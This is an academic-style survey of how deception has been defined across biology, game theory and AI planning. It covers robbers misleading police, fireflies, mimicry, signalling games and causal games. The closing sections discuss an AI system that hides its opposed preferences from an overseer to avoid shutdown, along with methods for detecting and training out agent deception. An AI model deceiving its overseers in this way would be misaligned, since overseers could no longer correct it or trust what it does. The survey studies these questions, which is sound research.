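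### Rewards that depend on what the observer believes

The observer's beliefs matter to the convoy only because he acts on them. Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Deception in Optimal Control*, represent this with a belief-induced reward, which depends on the deceiver's situation and actions and on the observer's current beliefs. They define deception as any use of knowledge about the observer's beliefs, or about how those beliefs affect the reward, to choose a better course of action.

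In the main example, robbers head for one of three banks while the police watch every move. The robbers gain 10 for each time step they spend in their bank while the police suspect a different one, and lose 10 for each step they spend there while the police suspect the right one. At each step, the police keep their current belief with 90% probability. Otherwise they switch to one of the banks that the robbers' last move approached, if there is one.

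If the robbers go straight to the bank and stay there, their average reward per step falls towards −10. With the best policy, it is about 3.9. Under that policy, they stay in the bank until the police catch on, walk towards another bank until the police suspect that one, and then return. This works indefinitely because the police don't remember being deceived before.

Ornik and Topcu's definition covers much more than deception. For example, a pedestrian who steps conspicuously towards a crossing uses what she knows about a driver's beliefs to make him stop. This benefits her, but the driver is right about where she is going, so the error clause of the perceptual definition excludes her case.

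Liu and colleagues extended deceptive planning to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards how to act. Their deceiver first learns how valuable each action is for each possible goal, then chooses its path by one of two methods. The ambiguity method picks the action that leaves the observer most uncertain, as long as it makes progress towards the real goal, and it drops decoy goals that have become implausible. The irrationality method balances progress towards the real goal with behaviour that makes sense for none of the goals.

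An experiment compared these methods with an honest agent on 50 maps, using an automated observer that didn't expect deception. Average simulation was −0.24 for the honest agent, −0.16 for the ambiguity method, and −0.13 and −0.009 for weaker and stronger versions of the irrationality method. All four averages are negative, so the observer usually still thought the real goal likelier than any decoy. The stronger irrationality method nearly produced a tie between the real goal and the likeliest decoy, but some of its paths were more than four times as long as the honest ones. The methods mostly made the observer less sure of the real goal, which fits their aim of dissimulation.

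Benke, Papasimeon and Miller (2021), in *Modelling Strategic Deceptive Planning in Adversarial Multi-Agent Systems*, criticise this line of work for treating a less accurate observer as success in itself. They suggest that a military planner, who has some further aim, should work backwards from it by asking what the enemy would have to do for the mission to succeed, what he would have to believe to do it, and which of his uncertainties or biases could produce that belief. The planner should also find any honest plan that would achieve the aim more efficiently. They include Ornik and Topcu in the criticism, which seems harsh, since the robbers in that work fool the police only in order to rob a bank. They did not implement their proposal in the paper.

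### When the deceiver has the wrong model

All these calculations assume that the deceiver knows much about how the observer thinks. Ornik and Topcu name three things it may not know: what the observer currently believes, how those beliefs change, and what the observer will do about them. The robbers' average reward fell only from 3.9 to about 3.5 when they knew only that the police's chance of reconsidering was between 5% and 20%. It fell by about the same amount when they knew only a range for the reward. Not knowing what the police believed at each moment lowered their reward more, but they still did far better than by going straight to the bank.

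A confident mistake can also hurt the deceiver. Robbers who planned for a 10% chance of reconsidering lost little if the true figure was close to that, but clearly lost out once it was more than 10 percentage points away. These results probably overstate how robust deception is. As Ornik and Topcu say, the same trick works on all of these police, so the robbers have little reason to change their general approach whatever the exact numbers.

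A mistake about which goals the observer is considering could be more serious. In the two-goal example, an observer who has never thought of the decoy gives the real goal a probability of 100% wherever the traveller walks. An observer who has never thought of the real goal will be wrong whatever route the traveller takes, so the traveller can't claim credit for deceiving him.

### Observers who expect deception

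The naive formula uses only the difference in wasted steps between the two goals, not the amount of waste. A path that wastes 40 steps for the real goal and 44 for the decoy gives the real goal a probability of 98%, the same as if the waste were 0 and 4. But someone who walks 40 steps out of their way is probably lost or hiding something, and a suspicious observer would take that into account.

Liu and colleagues knew of only one recogniser that allowed for deception in this kind of task, which Masters and Sardina had published in 2019. It wouldn't have been a fair test because the irrationality method uses the same idea. Liu and colleagues instead recruited 69 people, warned them that the agent might try to hide its destination, and showed them the first 25%, 50% or 75% of various paths.

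After 25% of a path, people did little better than chance. Overall they were less accurate than the automated observer, even on honest paths. Early in the honest paths, they tended to rate some wrong goal above the real one, presumably because they mistook genuine progress for a feint. The deceptive methods still fooled people at 75%, by which point the automated observer favoured the real goal on average. But Liu and colleagues warned every participant, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the warning helped. The participants also had little incentive to try hard.

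Rostobaya and colleagues study a more capable observer. In their game, an attacker travels to one of two goals, and a defender commits resources to one of the goals after each move. The defender can't move the resources later, and the attacker wants as few as possible at its real goal. Both sides know how likely each goal was at the start, and the defender plans for the possibility of deception.

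The defender's best strategy is to put resources at the goal that was likelier at the start if a move brings the attacker closer to it than ever before. If the move makes no new progress towards that goal, the defender puts them at the other goal, and if it makes only partial progress, he chooses at random.

Suppose the western goal on the two-goal grid is more likely. An attacker that wants the western goal will face at least 10 units of resources on average, whatever path it takes. An attacker that wants the eastern goal can walk 7 squares north before turning east and face only 3 units. A defender who knew the real goal would have placed 10 units there in either case, so deception helps only the attacker with the less likely goal.

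When there are obstacles, the attacker may need to randomise. In one example, the likelier goal has an initial probability of 60%. An attacker with that goal leaves the shared route early a third of the time and stays on it longer the rest of the time. Out of 100 attackers, 60 have the likelier goal and 40 of those stay on the shared route, as do all 40 with the other goal. A defender who sees an attacker there should therefore give each goal a 50% probability. That belief is correct, so at this stage the defender is uncertain but not deceived under the perceptual definition.

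In that example, the defender who expected deception placed an average of 11.4 units at the real goal, compared with 11 for a defender who used the naive formula. The advantage is small, although an attacker that knew it faced a naive defender could presumably have exploited him further. On larger grids without obstacles, the two defenders did equally well. Against the defender who expected deception, attackers did better by staying ambiguous than by heading for the decoy. From some starting positions, they did best by going straight to the real goal.

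Observers can also learn from experience. Masters and Sardina had already warned that their assumptions suited a first meeting better than a repeated one. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, using a neural network as the observer over 400 successive journeys. On each journey, the network received roughly the first half of the path and predicted which of five goals the traveller was heading for. It then learned from the complete path and the true goal.

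Liu's ambiguity method worked fairly well at first, because the network had trained only on honest paths. But its routes hardly changed, and the network soon learned them. A deceiver that adjusted its route after each journey also became predictable, because it was always responding to what the observer had learned. Cao and colleagues' method also adjusts the deceiver's starting strategy every two journeys, so that it works better after the network has learned more. This deceiver kept the probability of the real goal lowest throughout, but its paths were slightly longer.

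They credit the method's success to anticipating how the observer will learn. The version they tested may not do much of this, because it leaves out second-order terms to simplify the calculation. The method also produced much more varied paths, which alone may explain its success.

Some recent planners still assume a naive observer. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) extends deceptive planning to groups of agents, but its adversary is a passive observer who expects every agent to take an optimal path.

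Even Cao and colleagues' deceiver gradually became less effective. In a further test, pirates used the observer's predictions to chase the traveller, and they caught it more often as the observer gained experience, whichever method the traveller used. Cao and colleagues' method slowed this decline, but it relied on seeing the observer's prediction after every journey, which a real convoy could rarely do.

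## Definitions without intention, from mimicry and signalling games

The convoy and the bank robbers mislead their observers on purpose. A stick insect misleads birds without intending to, but its resemblance to a twig is not an accident, because birds ate the relatives that looked less like twigs. Philosophers of biology have tried to define deception so that it includes the insect but not every misleading accident. Some start from mimicry and others from game theory.

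### Deception as a kind of mimicry

*Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023) defines deception as a kind of mimicry, whereas many writers treat mimicry as a kind of deception. In mimicry, a mimic resembles a model in a way that affects a receiver, such as a predator. The receiver doesn't have to notice the resemblance. On this definition, a trait deceives if its function is to put the receiver into the same representational state that the model would, but with false content, and it does this by being a partial copy of the model.

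A representational state is an internal state that is about something and can be right or wrong. The recogniser's report is one example, and the receiver needs no concepts or language to have it.

For the stick insect, the model is a twig. Both the twig and the insect put the bird into a state that amounts to "twig", and the content is true of the twig but false of the insect. The insect does this by copying a twig's colour and shape, though it also has legs and a gut, since a copy in every respect would be another twig. The function of the resemblance is to cause this mistake, because the mistake explains why stick insects look as they do.

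The predatory firefly also fits the definition. The model is a female *Photinus*, and the predator copies only her flash. The flash puts the male in the state that a female of his own species would have caused, and that state falsely represents such a female as present.

How good the copy has to be depends on the receiver. The tail of the spider-tailed viper looks only roughly like a spider, but it attracts birds that don't inspect it closely. The model doesn't have to exist either. One moth caterpillar looks like a snake without resembling any particular species of snake. Artiga and Paternotte apply this point to human lies. When the clerk falsely says she has posted the letter, she copies what an honest clerk would say after posting it, even if nobody has ever spoken those exact words. Her intention gives the sentence its function, just as natural selection gives the insect's shape its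 function.

The requirement of false content excludes some mimicry. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste unpleasant, so a bird that has eaten one learns to avoid both. The bird can't tell which it is looking at, but Artiga and Paternotte say the resemblance at most hides the truth from it. The perceptual definition also excludes this case, for a slightly different reason. A bird that treats the two butterflies alike has a single category for them, something like "tastes bad", and its report is correct.

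*A Biological Framework for Characterizing Mimicry in Cyber-Deception* (Templeton, Bishop and colleagues, 2019) applies the biologists' three roles of model, mimic and "dupe" to computer systems. A honeypot would be a mimic, with a real server as its model and the hacker as its dupe.

### Hiding without copying anything

The mimicry definition handles false recognition and substitution easily. It has more trouble with animals that receivers fail to notice.

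| Trait | Mimicry? | Deception on the mimicry definition? | Perceptual definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stick insect's shape | Yes | Yes | Substitution, if the bird sees a "twig" |
| A predatory firefly's flash | Yes | Yes | False recognition |
| The shared look of monarch and viceroy | Yes | No | No error |
| Colouring that matches the background | Yes | Sometimes | Blocked recognition |
| Markings that break up the outline | No | No | Blocked recognition |
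| Transparent wings | Undecided | Undecided | Blocked recognition |

A bark-coloured moth counts as a mimic, with the bark as its model. Whether it also deceives a bird depends on the bird's state of mind. If the bird holds something like "there is no prey here", the moth's colour has produced or maintained a false state, which is deception. If the bird has no state about prey, the moth has only stopped it from acquiring a true one. Artiga and Paternotte don't count this second case as deception because they think that if hiding the truth were enough, probably all mimicry would count, including the monarch's. They add that not much seems to depend on this.

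The distinction matters for the perceptual definition because the second case makes up a large part of blocked recognition. The bird hops on in both cases, so its behaviour doesn't show which state it was in. The perceptual definition treats hopping on as the answer "no". This avoids having to determine the bird's state, but may credit the bird with an answer it never gave. The cause clause limits this problem by excluding cases such as a bird on its way to water that wouldn't have noticed a bright orange moth either.

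In disruptive colouring, unlike background matching, bold patches on a moth's wings make the edges of its body hard to pick out. Artiga and Paternotte exclude it because the patches don't copy a model. Yet the bird may end up in the same state as it would with a bark-coloured moth, and for the same evolutionary reason. The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with their loose notion of a model. If a caterpillar can copy a snake of no particular species, a moth could perhaps copy a stretch of light and dark bark that exists nowhere.

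Transparency is harder still to classify. A butterfly with clear wings lets the leaves behind it show through instead of copying them, so a predator sees roughly what it would have seen without the butterfly. Artiga and Paternotte leave open whether this is deception, saying it depends on how much weight one gives to the difference between being misread and not being seen. Under the perceptual definition, both are errors. The only other thing to choose is the baseline, and an otherwise similar butterfly with opaque wings seems reasonable.

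The same difficulty affects the coat in the parked car. The thief sees a coat and correctly reports it as one. Under the mimicry definition, the driver has kept him ignorant but has not deceived him, unless he also concludes that nothing lies under the coat. Much of what Bell and Whaley call "hiding the real" would therefore not count as deception.

### Function as the explanation clause

The most useful part of the mimicry definition is the word "function", which fills in the explanation clause without mentioning intention. Artiga and Paternotte (2017) had already built an account around it in *Deception*. They use the word in a historical sense, in which a thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but they exist because they pump, so only pumping is their function. A screwdriver exists because its designer wanted a tool for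 driving screws, so driving screws is its function.

This separates deception from error. Tufted capuchin monkeys sometimes give alarm calls when there is no predator, which distracts dominant monkeys and leaves more food for the caller. A monkey that mistakes something harmless for a predator may cause the same false alarm, but misleading the others doesn't explain why it called. The abandoned harvester doesn't count as deceptive either, because its pipe is there to unload grain, and neither does the suspect who reaches into his pocket for identification.

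Most biologists instead define deception by requiring that the deceiver benefit and usually also that the victim lose. Artiga and Paternotte reject both conditions. They cite a chimpanzee, Yeroen, who had hurt his hand in a fight and afterwards limped only when his rival was nearby. Nobody knows whether the rival lost anything by leaving him alone, and it seems odd to have to find out before calling the limp deceptive. People also tell white lies that help the listener, and some will do so even when it leaves them slightly worse off.

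They found no real animal that deceives to its own disadvantage, so they invented examples. Suppose a monkey can spot a stealthy new predator before the others do, and warns them with the existing call for a different predator. The others flee in a way suited to the wrong predator, which is still better than staying put, but the caller makes itself easier to find. The trait could spread if enough of the survivors were the caller's relatives. An invented case can show that a definition is too narrow in principle, but it gives biologists little reason to change their practice.

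Because this account defines function by history, the first insect that a bird mistook for a twig was merely lucky and deceived nobody. That seems acceptable, since its case is much like the harvester's. But it also means that two insects with the same shape, both overlooked by the same bird, can differ in whether they deceive solely because of their ancestry.

One extension of the functional account covers people who mislead without meaning to, by separating the function of a behaviour from its result. When a hog-nosed snake plays dead, the function is to mislead and the result is that predators go away. A person may want the result without knowing that misleading others produces it. For example, women in Renaissance Venice used belladonna extract to widen their pupils because it made them look beautiful. Later research suggests that men are drawn to wide pupils partly because pupils widen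 with sexual arousal. If so, the extract worked by giving a false sign of interest, and the women deceived their admirers without intending to.

This conclusion relies heavily on the explanation being right. If men simply like large dark eyes, the extract misled nobody. It is also unclear that an admirer's recogniser ever reported "she is interested in me", as opposed to "she is beautiful", which was true. With the firefly, it is easier to say what the error is, because the male responds to a flash by trying to mate. (Whether human deception requires intention is a separate dispute.)

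The relevant function can also belong to the victim. Kurzban's blog post *Defining Deception* starts from the fact that animals respond to what they sense because it has usually been a good guide to the world. Some fish bite at small wriggling things because most such things in their evolutionary past were food. An anglerfish grows a bit of flesh that wriggles but isn't food. Kurzban defines deception as a trait that breaks a link between stimulus and world that another organism's makeup exists to exploit. The definition does not depend on costs or benefits.

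The link between wriggling and food doesn't have to be perfect. Fish will keep biting as long as wriggling things are good to eat often enough, even if some are lures. But Kurzban's definition has no condition on why the trait that breaks the link exists, so a strand of weed that happened to wriggle in the current would meet it just as the anglerfish does. Kurzban probably didn't mean to include the weed, since his example is a product of selection, but excluding it would require a condition on the deceiver as well.

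### What the firefly's flash indicates

Mimicry definitions need an account of what makes a state's content false. The philosopher Brian Skyrms avoided the need for one by defining deception through probabilities in a signalling game. A sender knows the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and acts, and both receive payoffs that depend on the state of the world and the action. Signals have no built-in meaning and carry information only because senders use them more often in some states than in others. The players don't need minds, so the model can apply even to bacteria.

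Suppose a male *Photinus* flies over a patch of meadow. There is a 40% chance that it holds a female of his own species, a 10% chance that it holds a predatory female and a 50% chance that it holds neither. Mates and predators always flash, and he sees a flash. The information that signal m carries about state q, in bits, is:

I(m, q) = log₂(P(q | m) / P(q))

| State of the patch | Probability before the flash | Probability after the flash | Information |
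|---|---|---|---|
| Mate | 40% | 80% | +1 bit |
| Predator | 10% | 20% | +1 bit |
| Nobody | 50% | 0% | State ruled out |

If the flash came from a predator, it has doubled the probability of the true state, but it has also doubled that of "mate", which is false and was already the more likely of the two.

Skyrms says that a signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of any false one. It is deceptive if senders systematically send such signals to their own benefit and at the receiver's expense, compared with what would have happened if the receiver had known the truth. The predator's flash is deceptive by this definition. It raises the probability of "mate" from 40% to 80%, and the predator gains a meal and the male loses his life, because he would have stayed away if he had known the truth.

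A genuine mate's flash also carries misinformation, because it raises the probability of "predator" from 10% to 20%. It doesn't count as deceptive under the payoff conditions, because the male would still have come down if he had known the flash came from a mate.

Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, object that Skyrms's definition of misinformation is too broad. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and lets you lift the third, which is empty. The probability that the ball is under each of the other two rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is also empty, so a false state has become more probable, and by Skyrms's definition you have received misinformation even though you have only learned something true.

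They therefore call a signal misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities as a whole less accurate. They argue that the firefly's flash works like the empty cup. It rules out "nobody", but a mate is still four times as likely as a predator. They conclude that the flash is neither misleading nor deceptive, though they allow that the predator is being "sneaky". They use the same argument against Skyrms's claim to have refuted Kant, who held that universal deception is impossible. Skyrms offered a game in which every signal deceives, but each signal only rules out a false state.

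With the probabilities above, whether the flash leaves the male better informed depends on the measure of accuracy, although Fallis and Lewis say that nothing in their argument depends on which measure is correct. The logarithmic rule uses only the probability of the true state, which has risen from 10% to 20%, so by that rule the male is better informed. The Brier rule adds up the squared errors over all the states. When the truth is "predator", the total is 0.4² + 0.9² + 0.5² = 1.22 before the flash and 0.8² + 0.8² + 0² = 1.28 afterwards, so by this rule the male is slightly worse informed. The total rises because the flash puts so much probability on one wrong answer. In the shell game, where the two remaining cups are equally likely, you have learned something according to both rules.

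A reader's comment on the essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* gives a stronger reason not to look only at the true state. A man is looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, east, south or west. Two thirds of the people he might ask want to help, and the rest want to send him in the opposite direction. The object is in the north, and an unhelpful witness says "south". Knowing how common such witnesses are, the man gives south a probability of 2/3 and north 1/3. The probability of north has risen from 1/4, so by the logarithmic rule the witness has informed him, even though he then walks south, away from the object.

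The same reasoning holds for the perceptual definition, because that definition applies to each category separately. The searcher's recogniser wrongly outputs "south", and it wouldn't have done so without the witness.

Skyrms's payoff conditions, which are supposed to ensure that a signal misleads for a reason, can also be challenged. In one of the games that Fallis and Lewis construct, a sender earns 4 by misleading the receiver, who gets 0. If he had known the truth, she would have earned 0 and he 10, so both payoff conditions hold. But in the same situation she could earn 12 by sending a different signal that tells him nothing. Her average payoff in that situation is 4.5, more than she earns by misleading him, so in a standard model of evolution the misleading signal becomes rarer over time. She benefits from the misleading signal, but the benefit doesn't explain why she sends it, which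 a function in Artiga and Paternotte's sense would have to do.

Martínez argues in *Deception as cooperation* that Skyrms's definition also counts some perfectly cooperative signalling as manipulative and deceptive. In these cases, the sender and receiver jointly manage a channel to serve two somewhat different goals, and neither takes advantage of the other.

### If receivers already allow for cheats

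One flash in five comes from a predator, and the male in the example correctly gives "predator" a probability of 20%. If evolution or experience has adjusted receivers to how common cheats are, it is hard to say in what sense any cheat still deceives them. This is the equilibrium problem, an equilibrium being a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own.

Fallis and Lewis accept the consequence. When predators first copied the flash, males still treated it as a sure sign of a mate, so a predator's flash lowered the probability of "predator" from 10% to 0, which was misleading by any measure. Once males had adjusted, the flash stopped being misleading. On the functional account, the first imitation was an accident because it had no function yet, while flashes sent after many generations of selection are deceptive. The two accounts agree only about the period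 in between, when selection had begun to favour the flash but males had not yet adjusted.

On the account in McWhirter's *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* (2016), as Fallis and Lewis describe it, deception occurs when an individual benefits from using a signal differently from the population as a whole. The receiver knows only how the average sender behaves, so an unusual sender can make him give the true state too low a probability. McWhirter holds that no behaviour is deceptive in a uniform population, which suggests that the flash in the example isn't deceptive if every predator always flashes. Suppose instead that only half of the predators ever flash. A male who sees a flash then gives "predator" a probability of 11% (0.05 out of 0.45). For a predator that always flashes, the right figure would be 20%, so she appears to be misusing the signal. It seems strange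 that she should stop deceiving males once all the other predators always flash too.

Another solution is to give signals a meaning that doesn't change whenever someone cheats. Birch (2014), in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, proposes that a signal's content is the information it would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, a stable arrangement in which different states produce different signals. For the firefly, that is presumably one in which only mates use this flash. The flash then means "mate here", and it is false when a predator sends it, however well males have adjusted their expectations. This establishes only that the signal is false, but a false message that lures the receiver to his death meets most of what anyone would require of deception. A related definition supplies the rest by requiring that the signal raise the probability of a state in which the receiver's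 response would have benefited him, and that selection have maintained the sender's strategy partly because he responds that way.

Skyrms later took a similar approach with Jeffrey Barrett. According to *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, they take a signal's meaning from the part of the game in which sender and receiver have a common interest. A male firefly and his potential mate both want him to find her, so the flash gets its meaning from their exchanges, and the predator exploits that meaning. The essay compares a lie to a hole, which can't exist without something to be a hole in. Fallis and Lewis, in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, also offer a new account of content. On this account, mimicry misleads and deceives the receiver, which reverses their earlier verdict on the firefly.

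These proposals agree about fireflies mainly because mates outnumber predators four to one. If predators became more common senders than mates, it would be less obvious which separating equilibrium was nearest. Mimicry can apparently last for decades even in places where no honest senders remain. Victims there keep responding as if the signal indicated something other than a mimic. Judged only by what it correlates with, the signal reliably indicates a mimic, so every use of it would count as honest. To describe the victims' mistake, we also have to look at how they respond.

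The perceptual definition does this using what the male's recogniser reports. Suppose a mating is worth 10 to him, a predator costs him 20, and the flight down costs 3. Before any flash, his expected payoff from flying down is 4 − 2 − 3 = −1, so he flies on. After the flash, it is 8 − 4 − 3 = +1, so he flies down. If he approaches as he would approach a certain mate, his behaviour counts as reporting "mate". That report is false, even though his probabilities are well judged, and he would not have made it without the flash, so he has falsely recognised a mate. If experienced males instead landed some way off and waited for another sign, "cannot tell" would better describe their report, and the definition would agree with Fallis and Lewis's first verdict.

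The same payoffs show why cheats usually have to stay rare. If predators occupied 13% of patches instead of 10%, with mates still at 40%, responding to a flash would have a negative expected payoff for the male, so he would ignore it. Peter Godfrey-Smith counts a use of a signal as deceptive if the signalling would break down when that use became common enough.

Fallis and Lewis test this idea with an imaginary species that has three equally common kinds of female. Terrestrial females can mate on dry land or on the beach, amphibious ones on the beach or in the water, and aquatic ones only in the water. Terrestrial and amphibious females both prefer the beach, but a male who knew which he had met would choose dry land with a terrestrial female and water with an amphibious one. So terrestrial females signal "terrestrial" 7 times out of 9 and "amphibious" otherwise, while amphibious females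 signal "amphibious" 7 times out of 9 and "terrestrial" otherwise. A male who receives "terrestrial" therefore gives a 78% probability to the female being terrestrial. Dry land is worth 10 to him with a terrestrial female and nothing with an amphibious one, for an average of 7.8, so he chooses the beach, which is worth 8 with either kind.

This is an equilibrium, and Fallis and Lewis argue that an amphibious female who signals "terrestrial" deceives the male. Her signal lowers the probability that she is amphibious from 33% to 22%, and she gains from the arrangement. Godfrey-Smith's test does not count the signal as deceptive, because the male would still choose the beach if amphibious females always sent it. Yet the test counts an honest amphibious female as deceptive, because males would start choosing the water if honest signals from females like her became common enough.

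The perceptual definition conflicts with Fallis and Lewis here too. The male goes to the beach, which suits both kinds of female, and he would have gone there after either signal. His behaviour amounts to reporting "terrestrial or amphibious", which is true. His probabilities have moved away from the truth, but he hasn't recognised anything that isn't there. With fireflies, by contrast, a male's probability for the truth rises while his response is wrong. Anyone defining deception therefore has to choose whether the probability or the response matters.

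Some engineers don't face this difficulty because they use "deception" to mean ignorance. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception*, model a sender who reports a number, such as a drone's coordinate, to a receiver who has to guess the true value. They call the receiver "deceivable" over an interval if she learns only that the value lies in it. If she knows only that the value is between 6 and 10, with every value equally likely, her best guess is 8, and she knows she may be off by 2. This is closer to the jammed radar than to the dummy tank. A receiver who lumped different situations together, like the buyers in Ettinger and Jehiel's theory, could stay wrong about a particular case even at equilibrium.

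### Can a game represent deception at all?

Artiga and Paternotte think that signalling games lead to the wrong kind of definition. Their first objection is that some deceivers send no signals. On a widely used definition, a signal is an act or structure that evolved because of its effect on others and that works because their response evolved too. Birds did not evolve to receive signals from twigs, so a stick insect has no signal to imitate. Game theorists can answer, as Fallis and Lewis have, that a twig is a limiting case of a sender, one whose interests never change. This brings the insect into the model, but "signal" then covers almost anything that an animal can perceive.

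Artiga and Paternotte put more weight on the games' omission of representation. A player is anything that has payoffs and a rule for responding, and it need not represent the world at all. A definition of deception inside the model can therefore use only signals, strategies and payoffs. They argue that this leaves out something essential, because to deceive is to make someone misrepresent the world.

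They support this with cases that the available conditions misclassify. White lies count against any condition on payoffs. Fallis and Lewis already don't require that the victim be harmed, and they treat a sacrifice that helps relatives as a benefit to the sender's genes, so their definition covers the self-sacrificing monkey. They concede that people sometimes deceive with no benefit of any kind, and that signalling games may be unable to capture this.

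A true signal can also deceive. Suppose you know that a traveller distrusts you, so you tell him, truthfully, that a road is dangerous, and he concludes that it is safe. This rules out any definition that requires the deceiver's words to be false. It is less of a problem for Skyrms's definition, under which a signal carries misinformation if it moves the receiver's probabilities the wrong way, because the warning has made "safe" more probable to the traveller. The trick is still hard to model because the traveller must be mistaken about your strategy, whereas the simplest games assume that receivers respond as well as possible to the sender's actual strategy.

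In the first version of the functional account, a deceptive trait has the function of causing a "misinformative state", a term left for others to define. Critics pointed out that on Skyrms's definition of misinformation, a monarch butterfly would count as deceptive because its appearance raises the probability that it is a viceroy. If the term meant false belief instead, insects and reptiles could arguably never be victims. Artiga and Paternotte therefore replaced it with "false representational state", but they still have to explain what makes the firefly's state false, since a state that meant "a mate or a predator is here" would be true.

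They consider two answers to what the state represents, would accept either, and describe signalling games as complementary to their own account. The first answer is that the state represents whatever it evolved to respond to, which for the male firefly is a mate. The second takes the state's content from game theory, as in Birch's proposal or Skyrms and Barrett's.

Bacteria remain a problem because they exchange chemical signals, and one strain could presumably exploit another's. Artiga and Paternotte reply that bacteria can deceive if they have some minimal form of cognition, which they may. If they have none, the exchange merely resembles deception, because a cheat gains and a victim loses. The perceptual definition has weaker requirements. A bacterium that releases an enzyme when a chemical reaches a certain concentration has an input, a category and a response. Another strain that produced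 the same chemical to trigger that response could make the bacterium register neighbours that aren't there.

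## Definitions by false belief and intention

A signalling game can describe the predatory firefly without mentioning what she wants or what her victim believes. Other computer scientists keep both intention and belief. They start from the philosophers' traditional definition and try to define the two terms so that a program can check for them. Some papers on deceptive programs give no formal definition of deception. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, report a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39% of which gave none.

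### The defender who never retreats

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) represents a game as a diagram in which arrows connect chance events, the players' decisions and their payoffs. Further arrows show what each player can observe before deciding. To find out what a player would have done with more information, you add another of these arrows and work out the player's best choice again.

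In their main example, a defender is strong with 90% probability and weak otherwise. Only the defender knows which it is. The defender either stands its ground or retreats, and the attacker sees this before deciding whether to attack. The attacker scores 1 for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The defender scores 2 for avoiding attack, plus 1 for standing its ground when strong or retreating when weak.

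In one equilibrium, the defender always stands its ground and the attacker attacks only if the defender retreats. A weak defender scores 2 this way. If it retreated, the attacker would attack and it would score only 1. The attacker also does fairly well, since holding off is right nine times out of ten.

Ward and colleagues equate belief with what philosophers call acceptance. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it known it was false. The attacker holds off, as it would if it knew the defender was strong, but it would attack if it knew the defender was weak. It therefore believes that the defender is strong, and this belief is false when the defender is weak.

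An agent intends an effect if the effect was its reason for choosing as it did. One way to test this is to ask whether the agent would have made the same choice if the effect were going to happen anyway.

| What the defender does | Attacker attacks if it retreats | Attacker never attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Always stands its ground | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Retreats when weak | 2.8 | 3.0 |

If the attacker were never going to attack, the defender would do better to retreat when weak. Its reason for always standing its ground is therefore to keep the attacker from attacking.

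With these two notions, Ward and colleagues say that an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if:

- S intends to bring about T's decision;
- T believes φ, and φ is false;
- S does not believe φ.

The weak defender can see that it is weak, but it would stand its ground whether it was weak or strong, so on the behavioural test it has no belief about its own strength. It still meets the last condition, which only requires that the deceiver not believe the falsehood.

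The definition excludes two kinds of honest mistake. In one example, a submarine sends another the true location of a minefield, but noise garbles the message. The sender wanted the other submarine to steer correctly, so it did not intend the decision that the error produced. In the other, a tennis umpire with a 99% accurate view wrongly calls a ball in. He intends the player to accept the call, but he believes it himself. Under the perceptual definition, the explanation clause has to exclude both cases, since each victim is wrong because of what someone else did.

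### How close this is to recognition

Acceptance is very similar to the recogniser's report. A bird that hops past a stick insect acts as though it knew there was no insect on the branch, and would have acted differently had it known there was one. In this sense, the bird believes there is no insect. The definition doesn't count this as deception because it requires intention, and the stick insect hasn't chosen its shape for any reason.

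The two notions differ when the victim's mistake doesn't affect its decision. A commander who has already decided to stay away from the wood would do so whether or not he knew the tank was a dummy. He therefore has no belief about it, but the pilot's report to him is still false recognition.

The definitions also differ over what would have happened otherwise. Every defender stands its ground, so the attacker learns nothing from seeing one do it, and its probability that the defender is strong stays at 90%. It would have held off even if it had seen no signal. The cause clause therefore fails if the baseline is no signal, but holds if the baseline is an honest retreat. (The same problem arose with the clerk who lies about the letter.) The test for intention helps here because it compares the defender's policy with an honest one.

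But the three conditions as written do not require the deceiver to cause the false belief, although Ward and colleagues clearly mean them to. Suppose a shopkeeper cuts the price of umbrellas to get a passer-by to buy one. He wrongly expects rain, and he wouldn't buy an umbrella at any price if he knew the day would stay dry. The shopkeeper would have kept the old price if he had been going to buy anyway, so she intends his decision. She sells umbrellas whatever the weather, so she has no belief about rain in the behavioural sense. All three conditions hold, so she counts as deceiving him about the weather. The cause clause gives the better answer, that she does not deceive him, because he would have expected rain without the price cut.

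An earlier paper, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), defines when one player has an incentive to deceive another without referring to belief or intention. In its example, an AI system is equally likely to share its human overseer's preferences or to oppose them, and the overseer may shut it down. At equilibrium, the system helps in either case, and the overseer leaves it running. The system has an incentive to deceive because it gains by influencing the overseer, it would have no influence if the overseer could see whether it shared his preferences, and the overseer acts differently than he would if he could see this.

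This covers lies of omission, and even cases where the deceiver blocks access to something it doesn't know itself. It would probably also cover the jammed radar, since the operator acts differently than he would if he could see the aircraft. The 2023 definition excludes the radar, because an operator who sends for another set is not acting as though he knew the sky was empty. That agrees with the verdict that he isn't deceived, because his answer is "cannot tell".

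### Training an agent not to deceive

Because the 2023 definition refers only to behaviour, a program can apply it. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, used it to train agents in two small games, one being the game with the strong or weak defender. In the other, a sender sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and sends a number to a receiver, who bets on what the sender saw. The sender usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it gains more if the receiver bets on the next number up, with 0 following 2. The receiver keeps following the messages because, even if the sender misleads him every time this happens, he is right 90% of the time, compared with 33% if he guesses.

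They compared two ways to prevent deception. The first removes the link between the sender's act and the receiver's decision during training, so the sender can't learn to benefit from influencing the receiver. The second, called shielding, starts from a policy known to be safe and adopts a better one only after checking every possible situation and finding no deception.

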